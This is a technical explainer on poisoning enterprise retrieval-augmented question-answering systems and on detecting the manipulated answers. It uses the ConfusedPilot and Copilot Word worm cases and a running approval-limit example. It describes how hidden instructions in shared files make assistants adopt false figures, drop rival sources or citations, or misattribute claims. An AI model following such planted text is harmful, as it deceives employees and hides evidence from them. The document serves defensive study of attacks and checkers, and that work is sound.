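# Detecting manipulated answers from enterprise question-answering systems: citation checks, source-consistency tests and their limits

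## How an answer gets manipulated and what can be checked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Companies use it to let staff ask about contracts, policies or sales figures in plain language and get answers drawn from the company's own files, usually with links to the source documents. One such product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, had 30 million paid seats in July 2026, according to *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026).

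The model answers from the text it receives, so a person who can change that text can change the answer. Write access to a shared folder or a wiki may be enough, without access to the model, its training data or the employee who asks the question. The false answer has the same format as a true one, including a citation, and often contains correct statements alongside the false one.

### From stored file to cited answer

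The system works in four steps: indexing, retrieval, generation and citation.

Before anyone asks a question, the system indexes the documents. It cuts each one into passages and runs each passage through an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. It stores these lists and later searches them instead of the files, so the index is a copy that can be out of date. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) report in *ConfusedPilot* that after they deleted a false report from a company drive, Copilot kept answering from it for a time, with a citation that led to a missing page.

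Retrieval starts with the question. The encoder turns the question into numbers too, and the system scores every passage against it. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, the score of a text $T$ for a question $Q$ is

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts and Sim measures how close two lists of numbers are. The $k$ highest-scoring passages form the retrieved set, which is what the model receives for that one question. In experiments $k$ is often five. Many commercial systems add a reranker, a slower model that takes the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates; Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, used one to narrow 100 candidates to five. All this scoring is about relevance. A false statement about approval limits is just as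 relevant to a question about approval limits as a true one, and the formula has no term for who wrote the text.

In the generation step, the system combines the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt, which the model uses to write its answer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues trace most of their attacks to this step. The model can't reliably tell the retrieved passages from the user's question, so it can follow a sentence inside a document as if it were an instruction.

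In the last step, the system attaches links to the answer, ideally one for each claim (a single checkable statement). The system generates these links as part of its output, so text in the retrieved set can influence them, although readers naturally treat them as a record of where each claim came from. Copilot also runs a compliance check before the user sees the reply, but that check did not detect when a source no longer existed.

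More people can write to such a collection than a company would trust to set its policies. The attacker in *ConfusedPilot* is an ordinary saleswoman who saves a file to the shared drive and gives colleagues access to it. The attack works even though she has no rights over the genuine report. Outsiders can also introduce false material through a file that an employee downloads and uses as a source. Documents drafted by the assistant join the collection when someone saves them, so an error in one answer can become a source for a later one.

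### False statements, hidden instructions, new files and edits

An attacker with write access chooses what to write and where to put it.

The simplest manipulation is a false statement, such as a wrong price or deadline, presented like any other content. The alternative is a hidden instruction, which is text meant for the model and often invisible to a human reader. It changes how the model puts the answer together, and may determine which documents count, whether the answer shows its sources, or whether there is an answer at all. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and studies only false statements. The distinction matters to a checker because instructions to a language model don't belong in a purchasing policy, so software can look for them. Zou and colleagues point to earlier work that detected such instructions with few false alarms. A false figure doesn't stand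 out in this way, because the sentence containing it may differ from the genuine one by only a digit.

An attacker can add a document to the collection or change one that is already there. An added document, called an injected document, may carry false statements or instructions. The genuine document is still there, so the system may retrieve both, and the two may visibly disagree. An in-place edit changes a genuine document, for instance by altering one figure. The true version then survives only in the version history, in backups, or in other documents that repeat the figure.

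Nearly all the measurements concern added documents. Lu and colleagues explicitly exclude edits, allowing their attacker to append one document per question but not to modify or delete anything. Zou and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also measure added texts. An edit to the authoritative document should succeed more often than a rival document, since the model has nothing genuine left to compare it with, but this is an inference that none of these experiments tested.

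### Two cases in Microsoft's Copilot

RoyChowdhury and colleagues set their 2024 experiments in a fictional company. Alice, a regional manager, has written a report that shows jacket sales rising in every district and recommends expansion. Eve, who works under Alice, adds a second report that lists lower revenue, falling sales and a decision to close the region. Bob, the sales director, asks Copilot how jacket sales are going.

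The attack failed when it used only the false report. Copilot gave Bob both versions, each with a link to its document, and a reader would have wondered which was right. (As printed in the paper, the first half of the reply pairs Alice's revenue figures with Eve's falling percentages. If that isn't a copying error, the model mixed the two sources within single lines.) A contradiction between retrieved documents can therefore protect the user, but only if the answer shows it.

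Eve's next versions carried control text as well as false figures. One addition made Copilot omit Alice's report, so Bob saw only the closure story, with a link to Eve's file. He could still have followed that link and noticed who wrote it. A second addition removed the citation too. A third made Copilot refuse the question, so Bob could get neither Alice's genuine report nor the false one through it. The answers changed only after a delay, which grew with the number of documents on the topic. These demonstrations used a 2024 product and are weak evidence of how often the same attacks would work today. They do show that an attacker can target the signs that sources conflict, as well as the facts.

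The second case is an attack on Copilot for Word, the version that drafts and edits documents, which the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published on 28 July 2026. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an employee who is writing a financial report and attaches a market analysis from outside the company, unaware that it contains hidden instructions. Copilot alters internal figures in the report and copies the instructions into it. When a colleague later uses that report as a source for another one, the same thing happens again without the original file.

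This is drafting rather than question answering, but the weak point is the same. The copying also makes authorship less reliable as a check, because after one step the altered figures are in a file that a trusted employee created and saved.

Microsoft had known about the attack since 6 March. Its first mitigation, a new editing mode, went live on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy confirmed that it stopped the original attack, but reproduced the behaviour the same day with a different attack that manipulated financial figures. The second mitigation, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. A day later Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6, the newest model then available. At publication the attack still worked with every mitigation in place, and Måløy wrote that no robust fix existed for the wider class of vulnerability. Three weeks later, in *Copilot w Wordzie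 miał pomagać w tworzeniu dokumentów. Mógł rozsiewać wirusy*, Lis (2026) still described Microsoft's fixes as blocking particular attacks rather than the whole class. Lis adds that the victim doesn't have to attach the file manually, because in one mode Copilot itself searches the company's files for suitable sources.

Gridinsoft's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* reports that there is no public evidence of anyone using the attack against a real organisation, and that merely opening or sharing the file was not shown to trigger it. Microsoft has documented a different kind of attempt in the wild. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, placed behind links and meant to make AI assistants remember those companies as trusted sources. These prompts targeted the assistant's memory rather than a document collection, but they came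 from ordinary businesses that had a commercial motive to influence what assistants recommend and ready-made tools for doing so.

### How often the attacks work

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues, whose results are the reference point, chose 100 factual questions for each of three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and added five false texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. With GPT-4, the figures were 97%, 93% and 92%. Injected instructions succeeded less often on PaLM 2, at 62%, 93% and 71%.

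Those numbers come from a test in which the model received almost no genuine passages. The system retrieved five passages, the attacker had supplied five, and on Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved passages were the attacker's. In the Copilot case, by contrast, Alice's report was present alongside Eve's. The scoring was also lenient. It counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so Copilot's first reply to Bob, which gave both versions side by side, could have passed for a successful attack. The lenient scoring seems to have had a modest effect. When the researchers judged the Natural Questions replies by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose to 98% for PaLM 2.

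Two studies from 2026 change the overall assessment in opposite directions. The table shows their results on Natural Questions for one small open model, Llama 3 8B.

| Study | Attack | Injected documents per question | Reranker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 5 | No | 72.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Injected instructions | 5 | No | 67.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 5 | Yes | 34.8% |
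| Yang and colleagues | Injected instructions | 5 | Yes | 2.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Their stronger attack | 5 | Yes | 72.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Their stronger attack | 1 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 1 | No | 32% |
| Lu and colleagues | ToxicRAG | 1 | No | 88% |

An ordinary reranker, trained only on harmless documents to improve search, halved the success rate of PoisonedRAG and nearly eliminated the injected instructions (middle of the table). Many companies already run one. But a stronger attack by Yang and colleagues, designed with rerankers in mind, restored the success rate to its old level. This attack assumes that the attacker has a copy of the reranker, which is plausible if the reranker is public. A version that doesn't need a copy still reached 63.0% on the same model.

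The ToxicRAG result suggests that an attacker may need only one false document per question, rather than five. Across three datasets and four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, one document succeeded 61% to 91% of the time, compared with 22% to 46% for PoisonedRAG when it was also limited to one. The top of that range probably overstates the attack's effectiveness. The Natural Questions collection held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 injected ones, so the attacker had written nearly half of it. The 61% to 63% rate on MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, is a better guide to how the attack would perform on a real collection, although the MS-MARCO collection was still small.

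Lu and colleagues also found that search rank did not determine whether an attack succeeded. With PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, an injected document ranked first 90% of the time, but the attack succeeded on less than half the questions with every model. With ToxicRAG, an injected document ranked first only 47% of the time, but the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions. The ranking figures are rough because they count any injected document, including those written for other questions. Once a false document is anywhere in the retrieved set, its content seems to matter more than its rank.

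It is uncertain how far these results apply to the systems companies run in late 2026, because their models are usually much larger than 8 billion parameters and vendors put filters around them. Måløy's result on GPT-5.6 shows that the attack can still work on a newer model, but not how often it succeeds. Together, the results suggest that one well-made document can mislead a small model more often than not, and that it isn't safe to assume a large commercial model is immune.

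Attack success rate describes the attack. A check on answers needs two figures of its own. Recall is the share of manipulated answers that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean answers that it flags wrongly. If a check flags 80 of 100 manipulated answers and 50 of 1,000 clean ones, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate 5%. Neither figure means much without the other, because a check that flags everything has perfect recall. (Some attack studies use "recall" for something else, the share of injected texts that the search step retrieves.)

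### A running example

A small example makes it easier to see what each check can and cannot catch. A company's collection contains four documents:

- D1, a supplier contract. Invoices are due in 45 days.
- D2, the purchasing policy. Finance approves purchases above $20,000.
- D3, a wiki page that the attacker can edit. The limit is now $60,000.
- D4, an FAQ that refers readers to the policy for the approval limit and gives no figure.

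An employee asks when the supplier's invoice is due and above what amount finance must approve a purchase. The correct answer gives 45 days, citing D1, and $20,000, citing D2. The attacker wants staff to believe that a $50,000 purchase needs no approval.

| Variant | Due date | Approval limit | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 days, citing D1 | $60,000, citing D3 | The model took the attacker's figure and cited the attacker's page |
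| B | 45 days, citing D1 | $60,000, citing D2 | The model took the attacker's figure and credited it to the genuine policy |
| C | 45 days, citing D1 | Not mentioned | The answer leaves out the approval rule |
| D | 45 days, citing D1 | $60,000, citing D2 | There is no D3; the attacker has edited the policy itself |

The due date is deliberately correct in every variant. Variants A, B and D are blended answers, in which some claims come from genuine documents and others from the attacker. A reader who spot-checks the first claim finds it correct and may well stop there. A check that gives the whole answer a single score can also miss the false claims, because half of what it scores is true.

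Variants B and D look identical on the screen, with the same figure and the same link. The employee can tell them apart only by opening the policy, which gives $20,000 in variant B and $60,000 in variant D. Variant B is citation laundering, which means crediting an attacker's claim to a trusted document that does not support it.

Variant C contains no false claim, so it is not a blended answer. An experimenter who counts only replies containing "$60,000" would record the attack as a failure, even though the employee still doesn't learn that the rule exists. *ConfusedPilot* showed that control text can keep information out of a reply in this way.

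### Four questions for a checker

The first check is whether the cited document supports the claim, either by stating it or by implying it. This takes the least work of the four checks because it needs only the answer and the cited text. Variant B fails because D2 gives $20,000. Variant A passes because the wiki page gives $60,000, and variant D also passes. Variant C passes because its only claim is supported.

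A checker can also examine the supporting document's provenance, which is the record of who wrote it, who could change it, and when it changed. In variant A, provenance gives the checker a reason to doubt the $60,000 figure, because it comes from a page that any employee can edit, while the policy belongs to the finance department. In variant D, the policy has the right author and owner, so only the date of the last change or the name of the person who made it could reveal the manipulation. Provenance makes variant B's answer look more trustworthy, because the document it cites has an impeccable origin.

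Another check is agreement, meaning whether other, independently written documents give the same figure. In variants A, B and C, the collection contains both $20,000 and $60,000, so a checker who compares the documents directly will find the conflict even if the answer omits it. Bob could have been warned this way. The comparison works only if the collection contains the genuine figure and the checker's search finds it. In variant D, the FAQ points to the policy without repeating the limit, so nothing in the collection contradicts the edit.

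The last question is whether the model used the document it cites, which is called citation faithfulness. This differs from support because a model can take a claim from one document and cite another that happens to contain the same claim. In variant B, the figure came from D3, but the link leads to D2. In variant C, if text in D3 caused the model to omit the approval rule, the answer depends on a document it never mentions. In variant D, the model did use the policy it cites, but the figure is still wrong.

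## Checking that each cited document supports the claim

The support check compares a claim with the passage its citation points to. Software can run the check on every answer before the employee sees it, without knowing who wrote either text. The check has five steps: split the answer into claims, pair each claim with its citation, fetch the cited passage, judge whether the passage supports the claim, and combine the verdicts into a decision about the whole answer. Variant B of the running example, where the answer attributes the attacker's $60,000 figure to the genuine policy, passes or fails depending on how these steps are implemented.

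### Splitting the answer and pairing claims with citations

The sentence is the easiest unit to check. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers that splits them at sentence boundaries. But a sentence can contain several facts. If the cited document supports only one of the two facts in "Invoices are due in 45 days, and finance approves purchases above $60,000," a single verdict on the sentence must either reject the supported fact or accept the unsupported one.

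Checkers miss more unsupported statements when they read larger units of text. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) compared a checker that reads a news summary one sentence at a time with a commercial model that reads the whole summary at once. Of 57 summaries containing an unsupported statement, the first caught 33 and the second 21. In eight of the 15 cases that only the first got right, it did so by isolating a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary. The numbers are small, and Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, but the result is relevant because a blended answer also places false details among accurate ones.

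Splitting an answer into claims can separate a claim from the context it needs. If "it takes effect in March" is checked alone, the checker can't tell what takes effect. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) criticise ALCE in *CiteEval* for judging each sentence alone without working out what "it" refers to. Each claim can be rewritten to name the supplier, policy or year, so that it can be understood by itself. Splitting also produces more verdicts per answer, and so more chances of a false alarm.

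Pairing claims with citations requires a rule for which claims each citation covers. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts each citation as covering only the nearest claim sentence before it. The study tested 14 language models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines, with instructions to cite every claim. Eleven cited a source for over 90% of their claim sentences, but GLM-4.7-Flash did so for 66.1% and GPT-4.1-mini for 49.6%.

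A claim with no citation should fail the check, as it does in ALCE. Xu and colleagues offer two settings, one that penalises uncited statements and one that skips them, on the reasoning that readers of a commercial product can judge only what it cites. Skipping them is dangerous when the goal is to detect manipulation, because hidden instructions in the *ConfusedPilot* experiments made Copilot omit the citation. Some sentences do need an exemption because they reason from earlier parts of the answer, as a sum does. When Xu and colleagues had people trace statements to their origin, 9.3% were of this kind and 87% came from the retrieved passages. For a sum, a checker can verify the inputs and redo the arithmetic.

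### Fetching the cited text

A citation may point to a page that doesn't exist. A program can check this by requesting the address and seeing whether a page comes back. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) does this without a language model. In a company, this check would catch the case described earlier, where Copilot cited a report that someone had already deleted.

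A citation can lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of biomedical answers from three open models, covering 4,649 citations that led to real papers or trial records. Only 37.4% of them fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. These shares depend on which language model judges the citations, and a second model put the share pointing to the wrong paper at 10.6%.

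After confirming that a document exists, the checker has to decide how much of it to read, because a 60-page policy will probably contain some passage that resembles the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) measured how badly such resemblance misleads a checker. It altered genuine citations from US court opinions and legal briefs in controlled ways, then asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the statement. The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models saw only the text of the cited page, so they missed these errors because the page was on the right topic, not because the document was long.

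Some of those misses may not be errors, since the new page can happen to support the statement too. Legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, which is too little disagreement to explain the gap. An instruction to verify support at the cited page raised the catch rate on court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but also raised false alarms.

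The checker should also read the same text the model read. The live file may have changed since indexing, and an attacker who altered a document could hide the change by restoring the original after the system answers. Saving the retrieved passages with each answer avoids both problems.

Many tools compare the answer with the whole retrieved set instead of the cited passage. This measures groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved set supports the answer, regardless of who wrote the documents. For example, the faithfulness score in RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, is the fraction of the answer's statements that the retrieved set supports. Leung and colleagues point out that such a score covers the answer and its context as a unit and does not assess each citation separately. In variant B, the retrieved set includes the attacker's wiki page, which gives $60,000, so a groundedness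 check can give the answer a perfect score. Comparing the figure with the cited policy alone shows that the policy does not support it.

### Judging support

Exact text matching is the cheapest way to check a citation. If the system must quote its source word for word, ordinary software can search the document for the quotation. Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Claude Opus 5 gave a verified quotation for 98.0% of its claims in their test.

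The quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the others had partial support, meaning the quotation covered only some of the claim's details. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. So in most of the failures, the guidelines supported the claim but the quotation was too short. If a checker treats every incomplete quotation as a sign of manipulation, nearly all the answers it flags will be like these.

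Matching figures alone has the same problem on a smaller scale. One rule in Hobbs and Hinson's system compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. These counts make the rule look worse than it is, because supported claims were far more common in the test, but it can still reject a supported claim that gives the source's figure in another form.

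An entailment model, often called an NLI model (for natural language inference), is a classifier that says whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. It is small and fast. Its three outputs leave no room for partial support, which is a common verdict on real citations. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims that reviewers make about scientific papers, entailment models never exceeded a macro-F1 of 0.24, against 0.45 to 0.50 for the best language models on the comparable parts of the test. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a checker's positive verdicts are right with how many true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this over the possible verdicts.)

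The way a checker uses an entailment model's scores can cause as much harm as the model's own errors. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes an entailment model that recognised only 5% of the claims that lacked enough evidence. The pipeline scored each retrieved sentence separately and then compared only the "implies" and "contradicts" scores. For most of the misjudged claims, the model put over 90% of the weight on "neutral", but the small remainder decided the verdict. A support check can easily avoid this by counting anything short of clear entailment as a failure.

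A language model acting as judge can handle partial support, paraphrase and longer passages, and can give its reasons. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), such judges are known to favour text from their own model family, react to irrelevant features such as length, and sometimes contradict themselves on repeated questions. A judge also reads the cited document, so it is exposed to any instructions hidden there.

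### Attribution, citation recall and citation precision

Most published scores build on a framework that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement is attributable if it is true on the basis of its cited sources alone. Let $s_i$ be the $i$-th statement in an answer, $C_i$ the set of passages it cites, and $\phi(P, s)$ a judge that returns 1 if text $P$ implies statement $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

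$$\mathrm{AIS}(s_i) = \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i),\, s_i)$$

where concat joins the cited passages into one text.

ALCE turns this into two scores. Citation recall is the share of the $n$ statements that have at least one citation and pass the AIS test:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad r_i = 1 \text{ if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

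(This is unrelated to the recall of a check on answers.) Citation precision looks at each citation $c_{ij}$ and asks whether it contributes. A citation is irrelevant if it fails to support the statement alone and the remaining citations support it without help:

$$\phi(c_{ij}, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{ij}\}), s_i) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has $r_i = 1$ and the citation is not irrelevant. The answer's citation precision is the average score of all its citations.

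In variant B with one citation added, the answer gives the 45-day due date, citing the contract (D1) and the FAQ (D4), and the $60,000 limit, citing the policy (D2).

| Citation | Supports the statement alone? | Do the other citations suffice? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 for the due date | Yes | No | 1 |
| D4 for the due date | No | Yes | 0 |
| D2 for the limit | No | There are none | 0 |

The due date passes and the limit fails, so citation recall is 1/2. One citation in three is useful, so citation precision is 1/3.

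Joining the passages can hide a citation that doesn't support the claim. Suppose the answer cites both D2 and the attacker's page D3 for the limit. The joined text contains "$60,000", and if the judge accepts that as support, citation recall rises to 2/2. The only sign of the problem is lower precision, because D2 counts as irrelevant, but a harmless extra citation would lower precision too. A checker looking for citation laundering should therefore test each cited document separately, although this will cause some false alarms on claims that need two documents together.

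Gao and colleagues compared their automatic scores with human judgments. The entailment model agreed with people on 85.1% of citation recall decisions and 77.6% of citation precision decisions. Many of the disagreements involved documents that only partly supported a claim.

CiteEval, the framework of Xu and colleagues, changes what the judge sees and what it can answer. In place of the cited passages alone, the judge receives the full retrieved set $S$, the answer $R$ and the question $Q$:

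$$r_i = f(C_i;\, S, R, Q)$$

and its rating runs from 1 to 5. It leaves out statements that merely repeat the question or reason from earlier ones, and it can mark a citation down when a better source was available. One of their examples is an answer about Newton's first law that cites a science-fiction film script, where a physics book would have been more credible. AIS gives that citation full marks if the script states the law correctly.

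CiteEval's automatic version had a correlation with human ratings of 0.73 on individual statements and 0.67 on whole answers, compared with 0.41 and 0.22 for the AIS-style recall score. Part of the improvement comes from a stronger judge, since CiteEval used GPT-4o and the older score used a 2022-era entailment model. Another recall score, also run on GPT-4o, reached 0.61 on statements and 0.53 on answers.

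The wider view could help detect manipulated answers. A CiteEval judge evaluating variant A would have both the policy's $20,000 and the wiki's $60,000, and could flag the choice of source. But it would have to guess which document is more credible from the wording, which the attacker controls. Xu and colleagues built their test from ordinary questions and retrieved passages, so it doesn't measure how often the judge would guess correctly.

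### How accurate the checkers are

The standard comparison is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its test portion has 29,320 claims. The score is balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) gives as

$$\mathrm{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%.

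In November 2026 the best published systems scored about 79.5%. A year earlier, the HalluGuard paper put MiniCheck-7B, a small open checker with 7 billion parameters, at 77.4%. Two points is a small gain for a year in which language models improved so much. The labels may be part of what limits scores. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by specialists, every leading system scores around 60%.

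Hobbs and Hinson publish the two error rates separately, which is more useful than the average. Their system, GauntletScore, combines three commercial models. "Reader A" is one of those models used alone, and the company keeps the model's name secret.

| Claims checked | Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 datasets | GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% |
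| Average of 11 datasets | Reader A | 66.6% | 10.9% |
| RAGTruth (answers from RAG systems) | GauntletScore | 90.8% | 15.1% |
| RAGTruth (answers from RAG systems) | Reader A | 78.9% | 7.3% |
| News summaries of several sentences | GauntletScore | 57.9% | 5.0% |
| News summaries of several sentences | Reader A | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| ExpertQA | GauntletScore | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| ExpertQA | Reader A | 51.3% | 29.9% |

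RAGTruth is the closest to a company's question-answering system, and checkers do comparatively well on it. The news summaries are closer to a blended answer because most of them are right apart from one detail. Even the better system misses two in five there.

Most of the errors in these datasets are accidental mistakes by models. Deliberate alterations seem easier to catch when they plainly contradict the source. Leung and colleagues edited claims in a long report, changing dates, figures or names, and asked eight language models to judge them. The models rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the plain negations. But they were too strict, also rejecting 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims, depending on the model. A model's price did not predict how well it judged, and the eight were statistically indistinguishable on factual support. The test used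 a single report, and two of the eight judges had helped to produce the labels that a person then reviewed.

These results fit with Verma's. Most judges notice the contradiction when an answer claims $60,000 and the cited policy gives $20,000. They have more trouble when the cited page covers the same subject but never mentions the limit, because nothing on the page conflicts with the claim. An answer that attributes a false limit to a genuine document that doesn't state one, such as the FAQ in the running example, is therefore more likely to pass the check than variant B.

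Accuracy also varies with the kind of text. On about 3,000 short biographical claims, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that a small version of MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4o, with a macro-F1 of 0.83 against 0.84. On the fine-grained errors in *InFi-Check* (2026), GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 90% and MiniCheck-7B 68%. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that extra training on financial claims raised MiniCheck-7B's accuracy from 71.7% to 86.7% on the project's own test data, and by about six and four points on two outside financial datasets. The smaller gains are a more realistic expectation for a company that trains a checker on its own documents.

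Span-level detectors mark the specific words that lack support. They suit blended answers because a reviewer can see "$60,000" highlighted without rereading the whole answer. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-2B, to do this. On RAGTruth, it scored an F1 of 0.82 for deciding whether an answer contained an unsupported passage, but only 0.57 for marking the right characters. An earlier detector from the same line of work, *LettuceDetect* (2025), scored 0.79 on the first task, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4-turbo. The new model was much better at locating errors in Wikipedia text, with an F1 of 0.82, but a language model had inserted those errors and the detector had trained on similar ones.

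Kovács and colleagues also show that a checker can fail to tell right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar material. On answers containing program code, half of them wrong, MiniCheck-7B flagged practically everything, so it caught every wrong answer but with a precision of only 0.50.

### From claim verdicts to a decision about the answer

If the cited documents support nine of an answer's ten claims, the average score is 0.9. The answer then passes a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, even if the failed claim is the approval limit. An attacker can also raise the average by surrounding a false claim with more true ones.

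The alternative is to flag the answer if any claim fails. This catches the tenth claim whenever the judge does, but false alarms accumulate. If the judge wrongly rejects a supported claim with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a clean answer with $n$ claims is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f = 5\%$ and $n = 10$, that is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. Most of the rates in the table above are higher than 5%. Reader A, with a rate of 7.3% on RAGTruth, would flag 53% of clean ten-claim answers, and GauntletScore, with a rate of 15.1%, would flag 81%. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in difficult answers, which lowers these figures somewhat. To flag only one clean answer in twenty, the judge would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per claim.

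Honest errors also add up across the statements in an answer. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues (2025) on medical questions, which found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in their sources. Across the seven models they tested, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported. A rule that flags any answer with an unsupported statement will therefore flag many answers that nobody has manipulated, and the flag alone doesn't distinguish them from manipulated ones.

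Failing a claim only when two judges reject it reduces false alarms but also catches fewer false claims. If two independent judges each wrongly reject 5% of supported claims, the false alarm rate per claim drops to 0.25%, and the rate for a ten-claim answer to about 2.5%. If each catches 80% of false claims, they will agree on only 64%. Language models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so both the benefit and the loss will be smaller in practice. Hobbs and Hinson apply a similar rule, counting a contradiction only when two of their three models agree. On a sample of 2,992 claims, their system accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than the strictest model alone and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

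Some false claims also do more harm than others, so a company can apply the any-failure rule to amounts, dates, names and approval requirements, and use a more tolerant rule for background statements. This leaves perhaps two or three strictly checked claims per answer. At a 5% error rate, checking two such claims produces a false alarm in about 10% of clean answers.

### Correct evidence about the wrong thing

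A cited passage can state the claim word for word and still not support it, because the passage is about something else. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies this error in medical question answering, where a system asked about one drug may present trial results for another. Every sentence comes from a real document, so the answer passes checks for invented facts, groundedness and valid citations. Across 13 models, the failure rate under the most difficult test conditions ranged from 8% to 87%, and models with extra medical training were among the worst. In a deployed system, the error appeared in 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs, and in 13.6% of pairs with a recently approved drug.

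As a remedy, they also tested an additional check that the evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human labels, 97.0% of its flags were correct and it found 98.7% of the cases. The researchers say no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

The same mistake can happen with company documents. Contracts with two suppliers may share nearly all their wording, and the supplier's name may appear only on the first page. If an employee asks about one supplier and the answer cites the other's 45-day clause, the cited passage fully supports the claim "invoices are due in 45 days". The checker can catch this only if the claim names the supplier and the passage comes with its document's title or header, so this check also depends on how claims are rewritten when the answer is split. An attacker can exploit this too, because a document that is true about one subject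 can mislead when the system applies it to another.

### The running example and the limits of groundedness

The table applies both versions of the check to the running example, assuming that all the documents reach the model and that the judge makes no mistakes. "Cited passage" is the share of claims supported by their own citations, and "whole retrieved set" is the groundedness score.

| Answer | Cited passage | Whole retrieved set |
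|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| A: $60,000, citing the attacker's page | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| B: $60,000, citing the genuine policy | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| C: approval rule left out | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| D: $60,000, citing the edited policy | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Checking the cited passage distinguishes variant B from the correct answer, but groundedness doesn't distinguish any of the answers. A stricter judge might reject the $60,000 in variants A and B because the policy in the same set gives $20,000, but it would then also have to reject the $20,000 in the correct answer because the wiki page gives $60,000. The score depends only on the text of the answer and the documents. Like the retrieval formula, it doesn't account for who wrote the documents, so it would be the same if the policy and the wiki page exchanged figures.

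*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) includes a test in which a fabricated text supports a false statement, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. The model is told to answer from the text alone and scores a point for repeating the falsehood. This is a reasonable test of groundedness, meaning whether a model sticks to its documents. But the same behaviour harms the user when an attacker has injected the document, because the model repeats the attacker's false claim.

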